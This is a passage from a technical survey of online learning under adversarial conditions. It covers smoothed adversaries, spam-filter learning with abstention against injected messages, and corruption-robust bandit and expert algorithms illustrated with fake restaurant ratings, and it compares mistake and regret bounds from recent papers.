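Thresholds on the score can be learned when the adversary must draw each score uniformly from an interval of its choice, at least 0.01 wide, but can pick any sender address. If the supply of addresses is unlimited, this family of distributions isn't smoothed in the original sense. Learning is still possible because thresholds depend only on the score.

Learning becomes impossible if the adversary can make the intervals as narrow as it likes. Every score is still random, but the adversary can control it almost exactly. Learning also becomes impossible if 99% of messages come from a fixed distribution and the adversary chooses the exact scores of the other 1%. It can use its own messages to bisect, forcing mistakes in about 0.5% of all rounds, however long the learner trains.

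For thresholds and linear rules, the same families are learnable against oblivious and adaptive adversaries, but this is not true in general, even for d = 1. In one counterexample, every message has a separate possible reply for each number between 0 and 1, and a rule marks as spam exactly the messages on one chain of replies. For each message, the family contains the distribution that picks one of its replies at random. An adaptive adversary draws a reply to the latest spam message and labels it by coin toss, so every learner is wrong half the time, even though some chain always fits the labels. An oblivious adversary must choose in advance which messages to draw replies to. It has no chance of guessing which replies will be drawn, so it cannot follow the chain.

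Blanchard and Kpotufe's general conditions reflect this difference. Both resemble a finite Littlestone dimension, but with a minimum probability ε at each step. For an oblivious adversary and a class with finite d, the condition uses trees of pairs of rules, where some mixture of distributions in the family makes each pair disagree with probability at least ε. Learning is possible if, for every ε, the depth of these trees is bounded. For an adaptive adversary, the condition uses individual messages instead. A message is critical at level k if the adversary can continue for k − 1 more steps whichever label the message gets. At each step, the family must be able to put probability at least ε on the critical messages. Learning is possible if, for every ε, the levels end at some finite k.

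For linear rules and for classes with d = 1, the learner doesn't need to know the family, because a single algorithm achieves sublinear regret under every family for which some learner can. When some linear rule fits all the labels, this algorithm finds the region where all remaining rules predict "spam" and the region where they all predict "legitimate", then predicts the label of whichever region is nearer to the new example. On a line, this is the midpoint strategy.

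A family of distributions permits learning for every class with finite d exactly when it satisfies generalized smoothness, a condition from *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness* (Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin, 2026). The condition requires a single base distribution such that any set of messages, not just any interval, has small probability under every distribution in the family if its base probability is small enough. If the condition fails, there are infinitely many separate sets and a fixed ε such that, for each set, the adversary can choose a distribution that gives it probability ε. The adversary can then order the sets and bisect among them, which forces order εT mistakes on a suitable class. If the condition holds, some learners succeed without knowing the family.

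### Where would the randomness come from?

The main objection is that a deceiver has no reason to randomize. A spammer who can place messages exactly will do so. Spielman and Teng introduced smoothed analysis to study algorithms such as the simplex method, which is fast in practice although rare inputs make it extremely slow. As Haghtalab and colleagues explain, the model assumed that nature slightly perturbs every input, for instance through measurement error. Nobody in that setting was looking for the rare bad inputs, but an adversary is, so the randomness has to come from something the adversary can't control.

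Noise that enters after the spammer has acted can meet this requirement. If the provider adds a random number between 0 and 0.01 to every score, the spammer becomes a smoothed adversary with σ of about 0.01, whatever it sends. The provider loses some accuracy, because the guarantee now compares the filter with the best threshold on the noisy scores.

Knowing the base distribution μ matters a great deal when there are many features. Independent noise of width 0.01 on each of 10 features gives σ of about 10⁻²⁰. If the provider knows the range of the features, it can use the uniform distribution over that range as μ, and the regret bound then depends on σ only through log(1/σ), which is about 46. A learner that doesn't know μ would need more than 10²¹ messages before its bound of √(dT/σ) fell below one mistake per message.

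The spammer may also be able to undo the noise by selection. If it can see the noisy score before it commits to a message, it can generate variants until one scores within its target range. When the noise has width 0.01, reaching a target range of width 0.00001 takes about 1,000 attempts on average. The messages that reach the filter are then far more concentrated than σ = 0.01 allows, even though every score contained the full noise.

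The provider can't determine from its mail whether the bound holds. The bound has to hold in every round, given everything that has happened so far, and the provider sees only one draw from each round's distribution. Using a learner that doesn't take σ as an input removes the need to guess it, but the learner's guarantee still depends on the true value. The provider would therefore have to examine how the data arise: where the noise enters, how wide it is, and whether a sender can observe it or try again.

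Observed mail can at least be used to rule out some values of σ. If many campaigns each send copies of a different message, and each message makes up 10% of incoming mail at some point, then μ must give each message a probability of at least 0.1σ, provided that the 10% share reflects the message's probability in each round at that point. At σ = 0.01, there can be at most 1,000 such campaigns, so observing more would rule out that value.

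## Does it help if the learner may decline to predict?

The limits of the smoothed model don't bind a spammer who can place every message exactly. The filter could still avoid mistakes by holding doubtful messages for a person to read. A filter that held everything would make no mistakes but would be useless, so the theory has to penalize some abstentions. It cannot penalize all of them, because a spammer who keeps bisecting the range of possible thresholds forces the filter to abstain or guess in every round.

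Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, proposed charging only for abstentions on ordinary mail. Before the first round, the adversary fixes a distribution μ of clean messages and a true rule from the class. Each round then has four steps:

1. The adversary decides whether to inject a message.
2. If it injects one, it can choose any message. Otherwise, the message is a fresh independent draw from μ.
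3. The learner sees the message and predicts "spam", predicts "legitimate" or abstains.
4. The learner sees the correct label.

The labels of injected messages are correct too. A wrong prediction counts against the learner in every round, but an abstention does so only if the message was clean, meaning that it came from μ. The learner never finds out which messages were clean, so it can count its wrong predictions but not its clean abstentions. Goel and colleagues have in mind a doctor who sees unfamiliar symptoms, or a self-driving car that hands control to the driver in weather it was not trained for.

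### Abstaining whenever there is doubt

The most cautious learner predicts only when all the rules that fit the labels so far agree. It never makes a mistake, and for thresholds on a suspicion score it rarely abstains on clean mail. The latest of n clean messages can cause an abstention only if it is the highest-scoring legitimate message or the lowest-scoring spam message among them. Since clean messages arrive in random order, this happens with probability at most 2/n. Over a million clean messages, the learner therefore abstains fewer than 29 times on average. Injected messages can only narrow the range of scores on which the rules disagree, so they don't add clean abstentions.

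The same caution fails for rules that mark an interval of scores as spam. Until the learner has seen a spam message, a narrow enough interval around any new score fits all the labels. If clean mail contains no spam, the learner therefore abstains on every new score. It would do better to predict "legitimate" until its first mistake. That mistake reveals a point inside the interval, so the learner then has only two thresholds to find.

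### The weighted shattering potential

A general method therefore has to decide when a possible mistake would teach the learner enough to be worth the risk. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) bases this decision on a single number that measures the remaining uncertainty.

Suppose first that the learner knows μ. Let V be the set of rules it has not yet discarded, and let ρₖ(V) be the probability that the rules in V can label k fresh draws from μ in every possible way. Then ρ₀ is 1 as long as V contains any rule, ρ₁ is the share of clean mail on which rules in V disagree, and ρₖ is 0 for every k above d. The *weighted shattering potential* is

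Θ(V) = Σₖ βᵏρₖ(V), for k from 0 to d,

where β is a positive number that the learner chooses.

When a message x arrives, the learner splits V into V₀, the rules that label it legitimate, and V₁, the rules that label it spam. If Θ(V₀) and Θ(V₁) are both above ¾Θ(V), the learner abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label given by the part with the larger potential. After a mistake, it keeps only the rules that give the correct label.

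A mistake leaves the learner with the part that has the smaller potential. Since the learner did not abstain, that part has at most three quarters of the previous potential. The potential starts at no more than 1 + β + … + β^d, which is at most (1 + β)^d. It never falls below 1, because the true rule always stays in V. If the learner makes M mistakes, then (¾)^M · (1 + β)^d must be at least 1, so

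M ≤ d · log(1 + β)/log(4/3).

To bound the abstentions, take any k messages. If V₀ and V₁ can each label them in every possible way, then V can label those k messages together with x in every possible way. This implies that

Θ(V₀) + Θ(V₁) ≤ Θ(V) + E(x),

where E(x) is the sum, over k from 0 to d − 1, of βᵏ times the probability that V can label x and k fresh draws in every possible way. When the learner abstains, the left side is above 1.5·Θ(V), so E(x) is above ½Θ(V).

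The learner is unlikely to abstain on a clean message. If x is a fresh draw from μ, then x and the k other draws make k + 1 fresh draws, so the average of E(x) is the sum of βᵏρₖ₊₁(V). This equals 1/β times the sum of the terms of Θ(V) from k = 1 upwards, so it is at most Θ(V)/β. By Markov's inequality, E(x) exceeds ½Θ(V) with probability at most 2/β. The expected number of clean abstentions over T rounds is therefore at most 2T/β.

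For d = 1 and T = β = 1,000,000, the learner makes at most 48 mistakes and abstains on at most two clean messages in expectation, however many messages the adversary injects. With thresholds, the potential is 1 + βw, where w is the share of clean mail whose score lies in the interval that could still contain the true threshold. A message in the middle of a wide interval splits the potential roughly in half, so the learner predicts, and a mistake halves the interval. Once w is below 1/(3β), or one in three million, each part always contains more than three quarters of the potential. The learner then abstains on everything in the interval, but clean mail almost never falls there. If the scores of clean mail are evenly spread, the adversary can force at most 22 mistakes before w becomes this small.

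Goel and colleagues had proved a bound of order d² log T on mistakes and a bound of 6d on expected clean abstentions. Their learner tracked ρ_d until it was below T^(−d), then ρ_(d−1) until it was below T^(−(d−1)), and so on. Reducing each ρₖ could take on the order of k log T mistakes, which adds up to order d² log T. They conjectured that the dependence on d should be linear, and the weighted sum achieves this by counting every mistake against the same potential. For d = 10 and a million rounds, it allows at most 480 mistakes and still at most two expected clean abstentions.

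Running a standard online learner on a finite cover of the class, as the smoothed model permits, would not work when messages are injected. Goel and colleagues point out that the rules in a cover approximate the whole class only on messages from μ, so every rule in the cover may be wrong on injected ones.

### When the clean distribution is unknown

A learner that doesn't know μ might try to estimate ρ₁ by removing each past message in turn and checking whether the labels of the remaining messages determine its label. But if the adversary injects many copies of one message, each copy determines the label of the others. The estimate then drops towards zero, although the learner knows no more about clean mail than before.

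In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, Yu and Blanchard (2026) gave the first method that works for every class with finite d. It runs a huge number of learners, each of which treats a different small set of rounds as clean, and combines their recommendations to do nearly as well as a learner whose set really is clean. Against an oblivious adversary, this gives on the order of T^(3α) mistakes and d²T^(1−α) abstentions on clean rounds, up to logarithmic factors, for any α between 0 and 1/3. At α = 1/4, both grow as T^(3/4).

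Blanchard and colleagues improved this by counting sets of past messages instead of estimating probabilities. A set is open if the class can label it in every possible way while all other labels in the history stay fixed. The new potential adds βᵏ for each open set of k messages. Unlike a share, a count does not shrink just because the history gets longer.

This potential can grow by a factor of at most 1 + β per round, and each mistake still reduces it to at most three quarters of its previous value. With M mistakes in T rounds, (¾)^M · (1 + β)^(T−M) must be at least 1, which limits M to about 3.5βT for small β.

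To bound the abstentions, Blanchard and colleagues count the past messages on which the learner would abstain if they had come last, and prove that any history contains at most about 2d/β of them. An oblivious adversary fixes its injections in advance, so the first i clean messages are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The learner therefore abstains on the i-th clean message with probability at most about 2d/(βi), and summing these probabilities bounds the expected number of clean abstentions by order (d/β) log T. Giving older messages more weight removes the logarithm. For any 0 ≤ α < 1, setting β = T^(α−1) then gives on the order of T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) clean abstentions.

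Setting β = √(d/T) balances the two at √(dT). For d = 10 and a million messages, that is about 3,200, while the earlier d²T^(3/4) exceeds the total number of messages. With constants included, the proven limit on mistakes is about 21,500, or 2% of all messages.

### The price of not knowing the distribution

No learner can improve on this trade-off for every class by more than constant factors. The main idea comes from *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026), which proves a lower bound of order √T for d = 1.

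Suppose every message has b possible replies, and each rule marks one chain of replies as spam. The adversary picks a chain at random and divides the T rounds into L blocks of b messages. The messages in each block are random replies to the latest spam message on the chain, so exactly one of the b possible replies is spam. Until that reply appears, the learner has at least a 1/b chance of making a mistake whenever it classifies a reply it hasn't seen before.

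The adversary also leaves one block clean, chosen at random, and injects all the others. The blocks look the same to the learner, so each abstention falls on a clean message with probability 1/L. With b = L = 1,000, each risky message adds at least 0.001 expected errors, whether the learner predicts or abstains. A constant share of the million messages is risky, so the expected total is of order 1,000 errors.

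Blanchard and colleagues extend this to larger d by running d such chains side by side with the same clean block. Each block then needs db messages, so there are only T/(db) blocks and the average loss from an abstention is db/T. This equals the loss from predicting, 1/b, when both are √(d/T), and the total loss over T rounds is then of order √(dT).

At d = 1, a similar bound by Yu and Blanchard has better constants. In a million rounds, some oblivious adversary can force any learner that makes at most 48 expected mistakes to abstain on at least 325 clean messages on average. With a known distribution, abstaining on two was enough. The gap depends on the class, since thresholds also have d = 1 and the cautious learner handles them without knowing μ.

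The table shows how the bounds have improved. It leaves out constants, and in the third, fourth and fifth rows also logarithmic factors.

| Clean distribution | Injections | Result | Mistakes | Clean abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Adaptive | Goel and colleagues | d² log T | d |
| Known | Adaptive | Blanchard and colleagues | d log T | 1 |
| Unknown, d = 1 | Adaptive | Goel and colleagues | √T | √T |
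| Unknown, linear rules on two features | Adaptive | Edelman and Goel | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Unknown, any finite d | Oblivious | Yu and Blanchard | T^(3/4) | d²T^(3/4) |
| Unknown, any finite d | Oblivious | Blanchard and colleagues | √(dT) | √(dT) |

### Adaptive injections and hidden labels

When the learner knows μ, its guarantee also covers adaptive injections, because each clean message is drawn independently of the adversary's earlier choices. When μ is unknown, the proof relies on reordering the clean messages while keeping the injected ones fixed. This step can fail against an adaptive adversary, which can choose injections in response to earlier clean messages, so reordering the clean messages could change the injected ones.

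Yu and Blanchard's method of trusting many candidate samples avoids this problem for classes with a finite *reduction dimension*. In such classes, which include linear rules, fixing a limited number of labels can produce only a polynomial number of different subclasses on any n messages. For linear rules on p features, Blanchard and colleagues refined the method to make on the order of T^α + p⁵ log⁵ T mistakes and p⁵T^(1−α) log⁵ T clean abstentions. The dependence on T is nearly optimal, but for p = 10 and a million messages the factor p⁵ log⁵ T is about 50 billion, so the bound is uninformative at that scale. It remains open whether a learner can handle adaptive injections for every class with finite d when μ is unknown.

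Labels may also stay hidden after an abstention, for example if the provider quarantines doubtful mail and nobody reads it. With a known distribution, this makes no difference, because the learner updates V only after mistakes, and a mistake always reveals the label. With an unknown distribution, a learner that stored only labelled messages would influence which messages entered its history, and the clean ones would no longer be in random order. Blanchard and colleagues' learner therefore stores every message without its label, uses labels only to discard rules after a mistake, and restores all the discarded rules at regular intervals. Against oblivious injections, the bounds change only by constant factors and an extra term of order d log³ T in the number of abstentions.

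None of these methods is known to be practical. Computing the weighted potential typically takes time exponential in d, and Blanchard and colleagues leave open whether an efficient learner exists.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

The most fragile assumption is that the labels are correct. If the true threshold is 0.5 and a spammer gets one advertisement with a score of 0.9 labelled as legitimate, the cautious learner discards every threshold below 0.9. It then lets through all spam that scores between 0.5 and 0.9, without abstaining, until a correct label contradicts the false one and no threshold fits. The model therefore suits a provider whose own staff check the labels, but not one that relies on user reports. Labels are reliable in an example from Blanchard and colleagues, where a processor predicts which branch of a program will run next and running the program always shows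 whether the prediction was right.

Even honest labelling errors cause difficulties, because the learner can't safely discard a rule after one contradiction. In a master's thesis, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, Heinzler (2025) analyses a learner for thresholds when random classification noise flips each label with a fixed probability. Heinzler proves bounds on both mistakes and clean abstentions, and describes the analysis as the first of its kind. It covers one simple class and random errors, not labels that an adversary falsifies. The thesis also corrects inaccuracies in Goel and colleagues' proofs.

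The assumption that clean mail comes from one fixed distribution matters less, because the limits on mistakes hold for every sequence with correct labels. If ordinary mail changes over time, or if the provider has the wrong μ, only the guarantee on abstentions may fail. The proof allows some error in μ. Suppose no set of messages is more than 100 times as likely under the actual distribution of clean mail as under the assumed μ. The average of E(x) is then at most 100 times larger, and the learner can compensate by multiplying β by 100. At d = 1 and T = 1,000,000, this restores the bound of two clean abstentions and raises the limit on mistakes from 48 to 64.

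A provider with no good model of its mail could collect a trusted sample instead. Yu and Blanchard show that, against oblivious injections, d²/ε clean messages, up to constants and logarithmic factors, are enough to limit mistakes to order d² log(1/ε) and clean abstentions to order εT. When μ is unknown and labels are always visible, Blanchard and colleagues' method for oblivious injections doesn't need the clean messages to be independent draws. The adversary may choose them, as long as they arrive in random order.

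Letting the filter abstain on injected messages without penalty is convenient for the theory but may be expensive for the provider. Suppose a spammer picks a threshold at random and injects half a million messages that bisect towards it. The filter is wrong about half of the injected messages it classifies, so a filter with at most 48 expected mistakes can classify no more than 96 of them on average. It has to hold the rest. If a person reads every held message, the spammer has created almost half a million reviews.

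## What does corrupted feedback cost a learner that sees only its own rewards?

A restaurant recommender learns only from ratings of the restaurants it suggests, and some of those ratings may be fake. It can't pass doubtful cases to a person, as a spam filter can, because nobody knows what a diner would have thought of a restaurant they didn't visit.

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, introduced a model for this problem. It also covers click fraud, where bots repeatedly call up a competitor's advertisement without clicking on it. There are K restaurants (the arms of the bandit), each with an unknown average rating between 0 and 1. Each round has four steps:

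1. The learner sets the probability with which it will recommend each restaurant.
2. Chance determines the genuine rating that each restaurant would receive.
3. The adversary sees these ratings, the probabilities and all earlier choices, and can change any of the ratings.
4. The learner draws a restaurant and sees only that restaurant's rating, including any change.

As before, the corruption budget C limits the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change in each round. Unless stated otherwise, regret means clean regret, measured on the restaurants' true average ratings.

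### How a few early ratings can mislead a learner for good

On clean data, a learner can keep its regret to order log T. One way is *active arm elimination*, in which the learner recommends all remaining restaurants in turn and drops one when its average rating is clearly below another's. With T = 1,000,000, the range within √(ln T/n) of an average of n ratings almost always contains the true average. If two restaurants have true averages of 0.8 and 0.6, the ranges stop overlapping after about 1,382 ratings each. Each recommendation of the worse restaurant adds 0.2 to the regret, for a total of about 276.

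Suppose a competitor replaces every early rating of the better restaurant with 0. The averages become 0 and 0.6, and their margins stop overlapping after 154 ratings each. The learner then drops the better restaurant permanently, so it never sees the genuine ratings that would correct the mistake. Changing 154 ratings by 0.8 on average uses a budget of about 123, and the learner loses about 200,000 in reward over the million rounds.

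Algorithms for fully adversarial rewards, such as Exp3, avoid this problem, but their regret bound is still of order √T, up to factors that depend on K, even when every rating is genuine. Lykouris and colleagues wanted a learner that does nearly as well as elimination on clean data and gets worse only gradually as C grows.

### Clean and corrupted regret under full feedback

The extra regret from corruption is easier to analyse if the learner sees every option's loss after each round. In this setting, the options are usually called experts. Without corruption, the optimal regret for N experts doesn't grow with T and is of order (log N)/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the average losses of the best and second-best experts.

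With corruption, the optimal regret is of order

(log N)/Δ + √(C · (log N)/Δ),

as Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, proved. Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, had found an optimal order of (log N)/Δ + C. The two results are compatible because Ito measures regret on the corrupted losses, while Amir and colleagues measure it on the clean ones. Hedge with a step size that shrinks over time achieves both rates without knowing C or Δ.

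For N = 1,000 and Δ = 0.1, (ln N)/Δ is about 69. With C = 10,000 and constants left out, Ito's rate is about 900, while the clean rate is above 10,000.

Clean regret must grow in proportion to C because an adversary can hide which expert is better for C rounds. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two experts always has loss 0 and which always has loss 1. In the first C rounds, the adversary reports a loss of 0 for both. The learner has no information about which expert is better, so its expected clean regret over these rounds is C/2, even if it knows C. Its regret on the reported losses is zero over these rounds, because both experts seem to do equally well.

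The right measure of regret depends on what the adversary corrupts. If it corrupts the experts' actual predictions, as Ito explains, a learner that follows them suffers the corrupted losses, so regret should be measured on those losses. Fake ratings corrupt only what the learner observes, so clean regret is the right measure for them.

One calculation gives both rates. Let B be the total probability, added up over all rounds, that Hedge puts on experts other than the best one. The clean regret is at least ΔB. A standard bound for Hedge with step size s says that the corrupted regret R is at most (ln N)/s + sB. Since clean and corrupted regret differ by at most 2C, B is at most (R + 2C)/Δ, and so

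R ≤ (ln N)/s + s(R + 2C)/Δ.

If s is at most Δ/2, then R ≤ 2(ln N)/s + 4sC/Δ. Setting s = Δ/2 and adding 2C to convert to clean regret gives 4(ln N)/Δ + 4C, the bound Amir and colleagues prove when Δ is known. When C is large, a smaller step size of order √(Δ ln N/C) balances the two terms and reduces corrupted regret to order √(C(ln N)/Δ).

The adversary can force this square root by making the best expert look no better than the others. Closing the gap uses Δ of the adversary's budget per round, so a budget of C lasts C/Δ rounds. If N experts are equally good in expectation over that many rounds, the luckiest one still finishes ahead of the average by order √((C/Δ) log N), and no learner can predict which one it will be.

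### From a multiplicative to an additive cost

A bandit learner sees less than a learner with full feedback, so its clean regret must also be at least C/2 in the worst case. If it is given C, it can widen its margins to allow for the corruption. The adversary can shift an average of n ratings by at most C/n, so adding C/n to each margin keeps the best restaurant from being dropped by mistake. In the example with two restaurants and a budget of 125, the wider margins raise the number of genuine ratings needed per restaurant from 1,382 to about 3,400, and the regret from 276 to about 685, even if nobody posts a fake rating.

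Lykouris and colleagues avoid this by running two copies of elimination. In each round, the learner uses the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise. However the adversary distributes the corruption, the slow copy receives only about one unit of it on average, so it needs only slightly wider margins. Whenever the slow copy drops a restaurant, the fast copy must drop it too. The full method runs about log T copies at different speeds, so it doesn't require the value of C.

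The slow copy may take a long time to correct the fast one. In the example, the slow copy needs at least 2,764 of its own rounds to separate the two restaurants. With C = 125, it gets one round in 125, so this takes about 345,000 rounds in total. If the fast copy has dropped the better restaurant, the learner loses about 69,000 in reward over that time. In general, the bound for corrupted data is about KC times the bound for clean data, up to logarithmic factors.

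*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) replaces this factor with an added term. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret of its algorithm, BARBAR, is of order KC plus the sum of 1/Δᵢ over all suboptimal restaurants i, where Δᵢ is the gap between restaurant i and the best one. BARBAR divides time into epochs and estimates every gap using only the ratings from the previous epoch. It then recommends each restaurant a number of times proportional to 1/(estimated gap)², up to a limit that quadruples with each epoch. Even a restaurant that looks bad gets a few recommendations in every epoch, so genuine ratings can correct its estimated gap.

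Within an epoch, BARBAR draws restaurants at random. The adversary doesn't know which one comes next, so it can't save its corruption for the rounds in which the learner recommends a particular restaurant. Corruption of C′ in an epoch of n rounds therefore shifts each average by only about C′/n, which can hide a gap of about that size. In the next epoch, the learner may recommend such a restaurant up to about 4n times and lose about C′/n each time, for a total of order C′. With each later epoch, the error from this corruption shrinks by a factor of eight while the limit on recommendations only quadruples, so the additional losses halve. Summed over all epochs and K restaurants, the losses are of order KC.

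For ten restaurants and a million rounds, regret on the hardest clean problems is of order √(KT), or about 3,200. BARBAR's regret stays within that order if the corruption budget is of order √(T/K), or about 320. But its constants are large. With a failure probability of 1%, its first epoch lasts about 123,000 rounds, during which it recommends all ten restaurants equally often.

BARBAR can lose order KC. Suppose the best restaurant always gets a 1 and the others a 0, and the adversary changes all of the best one's ratings to 0 for one epoch. All K restaurants then look equally good, so the learner samples each of them heavily, and the next epoch is about K times as long. Gupta and colleagues show that a learner that knows C can limit the loss to order C by recommending the current leader more often, which makes every epoch long enough to dilute the corruption. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and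 Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) introduces a successor, BARBAT, that sets the length of each epoch independently of the ratings, so the adversary can't stretch it.

As with experts, regret can be much lower when measured on the reported ratings. Ito cites a bound by Zimmert and Seldin of order (K log T)/Δ + √(CK(log T)/Δ), and proves that it is optimal up to logarithmic factors. This bound is for expected regret, and regret in individual runs can be much higher. Lykouris and colleagues proved that any learner with regret of order (log T)/Δ on clean data has regret of order C with constant probability on some corrupted problems, even when measured on the reported ratings. Such a learner rarely tries an arm that seems worse, so if the adversary makes the best arm look bad, the learner will hardly try it for a long time.

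In an example from Gupta and colleagues, one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, but the adversary swaps the two rewards in a random half of the rounds. The arms look identical to the learner. Exp3 still has regret of order √T on the reported rewards, because its losses in the unswapped rounds and its gains in the swapped rounds cancel out. Its regret on the original rewards is about T/2.

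### Weak and strong corruption in linear bandits

A platform with 100,000 restaurants can't try each one thousands of times, but it can describe each restaurant by a vector a of p features, such as price and distance, and assume that the restaurant's average rating is a·θ for some unknown vector θ. A rating of one restaurant then helps predict the ratings of others. Without corruption, the optimal regret for general sets of actions is of order p√T, up to logarithmic factors.

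Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, compare two ways of measuring corruption. Let εₜ(a) be the change that the adversary would make to the rating of a in round t if the learner chose it, and let aₜ be the learner's actual choice. The two measures are

C∞ = Σₜ maxₐ |εₜ(a)| and C = Σₜ |εₜ(aₜ)|.

The budget used so far in this section is the weak measure, C∞. The strong measure, C, counts only changes to ratings that the learner sees, so it never exceeds C∞. If the adversary plans to lower one restaurant's rating by 1 in each of 10,000 rounds and the learner recommends that restaurant 1% of the time, C∞ is 10,000 but C is about 100.

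The strong measure corresponds to an adversary that changes a rating after seeing the learner's choice. Such an adversary might as well plan a change for every possible choice in advance and pay only for the one it carries out. If the learner knows the budget, the optimal regret, up to logarithmic factors, is of order

- p√T + √p·C∞ under weak corruption,
- p√T + pC under strong corruption.

Bogunovic and colleagues had proved that the term pC is necessary. In a simple case, p restaurants have no features in common, so the learner can't use the rating of one to predict the others. One restaurant, chosen at random, always gets a 1, and the others always get a 0. The adversary reports a 0 the first C times the learner recommends the good one, so until then the learner sees only zeros. On average, it recommends half of the other restaurants C times each before it has recommended the good one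 C times, so its regret is at least (p − 1)C/2. A weak adversary would have to plan the false rating in every round, even those in which the learner recommends another restaurant, so its budget would run out after C∞ rounds.

The learner that Liu and colleagues designed for a fixed θ works in phases, each twice as long as the one before. Within a phase of m rounds, it draws actions from a fixed distribution, then estimates θ and drops the actions that are clearly worse. If the adversary changes a rating of action b by one unit, the estimate for action a shifts by g(a,b)/m, where

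g(a,b) = aᵀG⁻¹b

and G is the average of bbᵀ under the distribution. The learner can choose the distribution so that |g(a,b)| is at most p for all remaining actions. The average of |g(a,b)| over a random draw of b is then at most √p.

A strong adversary can wait for draws with |g| close to p and shift the estimate by up to pC/m. A weak adversary must choose its corruption before the draw, so on average it shifts the estimate by at most √p·C∞/m. Over the 2m rounds of the next phase, errors of this size add regret of order pC for the strong adversary and √p·C∞ for the weak one, which are the corruption terms in the two rates.

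A learner benefits from the corruption being weak only if it chooses its actions at random. If its choices are predictable, the adversary knows the next action in advance and can plan to corrupt that action's reward alone. C∞ then equals C, and Liu and colleagues prove that every deterministic learner has regret of at least order p√T + p·C∞ in the worst case.

### Giving less weight to unfamiliar actions

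The available restaurants may change from round to round, for example with the diner's location, so the learner can't always follow a fixed sampling plan. The usual method estimates θ by least squares from all past ratings. It then recommends the restaurant whose estimated rating plus an uncertainty bonus is highest, so it also explores unfamiliar restaurants.

The uncertainty about a restaurant x is u(x) = √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x), where Σ is the sum of xxᵀ over past recommendations plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. It is large when the learner has seen few ratings of similar restaurants. A new rating then changes the estimate a lot, so a strong adversary can do the most damage by corrupting ratings of restaurants the learner rarely tries. Earlier methods allowed for this by raising the bonus in proportion to C, which adds a term of order C√T to the regret.

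He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, instead give each rating the weight

w = min(1, α/u(x))

in the least-squares fit. The influence of a rating is proportional to w·u(x), which can no longer exceed α. All the corruption together then contributes at most αC to the estimation error, on a scale where ordinary noise contributes order √p. Setting α = √p/C therefore keeps the effect of corruption at about the level of the noise. For p = 10 and C = 100, α is about 0.03, so a rating of a completely unfamiliar restaurant with u = 1 counts for only about 3% of a normal rating.

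The weighting slows learning about unfamiliar restaurants, which adds regret of order pC. When C is known, total regret is p√T + pC up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound.

### When the clean rewards are adversarial too

So far θ has been fixed, but diners' tastes may change, and in the worst case an adversary chooses a new θ in every round. The learner can't treat corruption as another change in θ, because corruption can depend on the learner's choice and need not be linear in the features.

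Learners in this setting usually divide each observed reward by the probability of choosing that action, which makes the estimates correct on average. If the learner recommends a restaurant in 1% of rounds, each of its ratings counts 100 times. A weak adversary gains nothing from this on average, because a change it plans for that restaurant has only a 1% chance of taking effect. A strong adversary can wait until the learner recommends the restaurant, and each unit of corruption it then adds shifts the estimate by 100.

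Liu and colleagues avoided such extreme weights, but their regret bound rose to p^(3/2)·√T + pC. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) reduced the bound to p√T + pC, again for known C and up to logarithmic factors. For p = 10 and a million rounds, the first term falls from about 32,000 to 10,000. Di and Gu's learner assigns each action a *radius*, which never decreases during play, and uses these radii instead of inverse probabilities to limit the effect of a corrupted reward. A term in the learner's objective offsets the remaining error.

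The optimal rates are now the same whether θ is fixed or adversarial. The table leaves out logarithmic factors and lists a source for each upper bound.

| Clean rewards | Weak corruption | Strong corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed θ | p√T + √p·C∞ (Liu and colleagues) | p√T + pC (He and colleagues) |
| Adversarial θ | p√T + √p·C∞ (Liu and colleagues) | p√T + pC (Di and Gu) |

For K actions, Di and Gu's bound is √(pT log K) + pC. To cover general action sets, which may be infinite, they run the algorithm on a fine grid of actions. The number of grid points grows exponentially with p, so this approach isn't computationally efficient. It remains open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve the same rate.

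These rates hold even if the best two actions are almost equally good. Zhao and Tan (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits*, studied the case where there is a gap Δ between those two actions and regret is measured on the corrupted losses. On clean data, regret can be small even if Δ is tiny, because other actions may reveal which one is best. For some such problems, the optimal clean regret is only a constant times log T, however small Δ is, but corruption forces regret of order √(C/Δ), or √T if that is smaller, once C and T are large enough. With infinitely many actions, the gaps can be arbitrarily small. Zhao and Tan give a fixed set of actions in the plane for which no learner can guarantee regret of order log T + √C. If C is about √T, the regret there is at least of order C^(2/3).

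### Corrupted gradients without a bounded set

In *online convex optimization*, a learner repeatedly chooses a vector of numbers, such as the coefficients of a logistic regression, and its loss in each round is a convex function of that vector. After each round it receives a gradient, which shows how the loss changes around the current vector. An adversary can falsify these gradients. The amount of corruption k can be either the number of false gradients or the total size of the errors divided by G, an upper limit on the length of the true gradients.

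If the learner must choose from a set of diameter D and no error is larger than G, ignoring the corruption adds at most kGD to its regret, because its choice is never further than D from the best vector.

Without a bounded set, the learner can end up much further from the optimum. Standard methods let the vector grow exponentially while the gradients keep pointing the same way, which lets the learner reach a distant optimum quickly. *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization* (Zhang and Cutkosky, 2025) reports an experiment that ran one such method for 400 rounds on a problem whose optimum was 1. When 20 gradients were reversed, starting at round 300, the learner moved away from the optimum exponentially fast.

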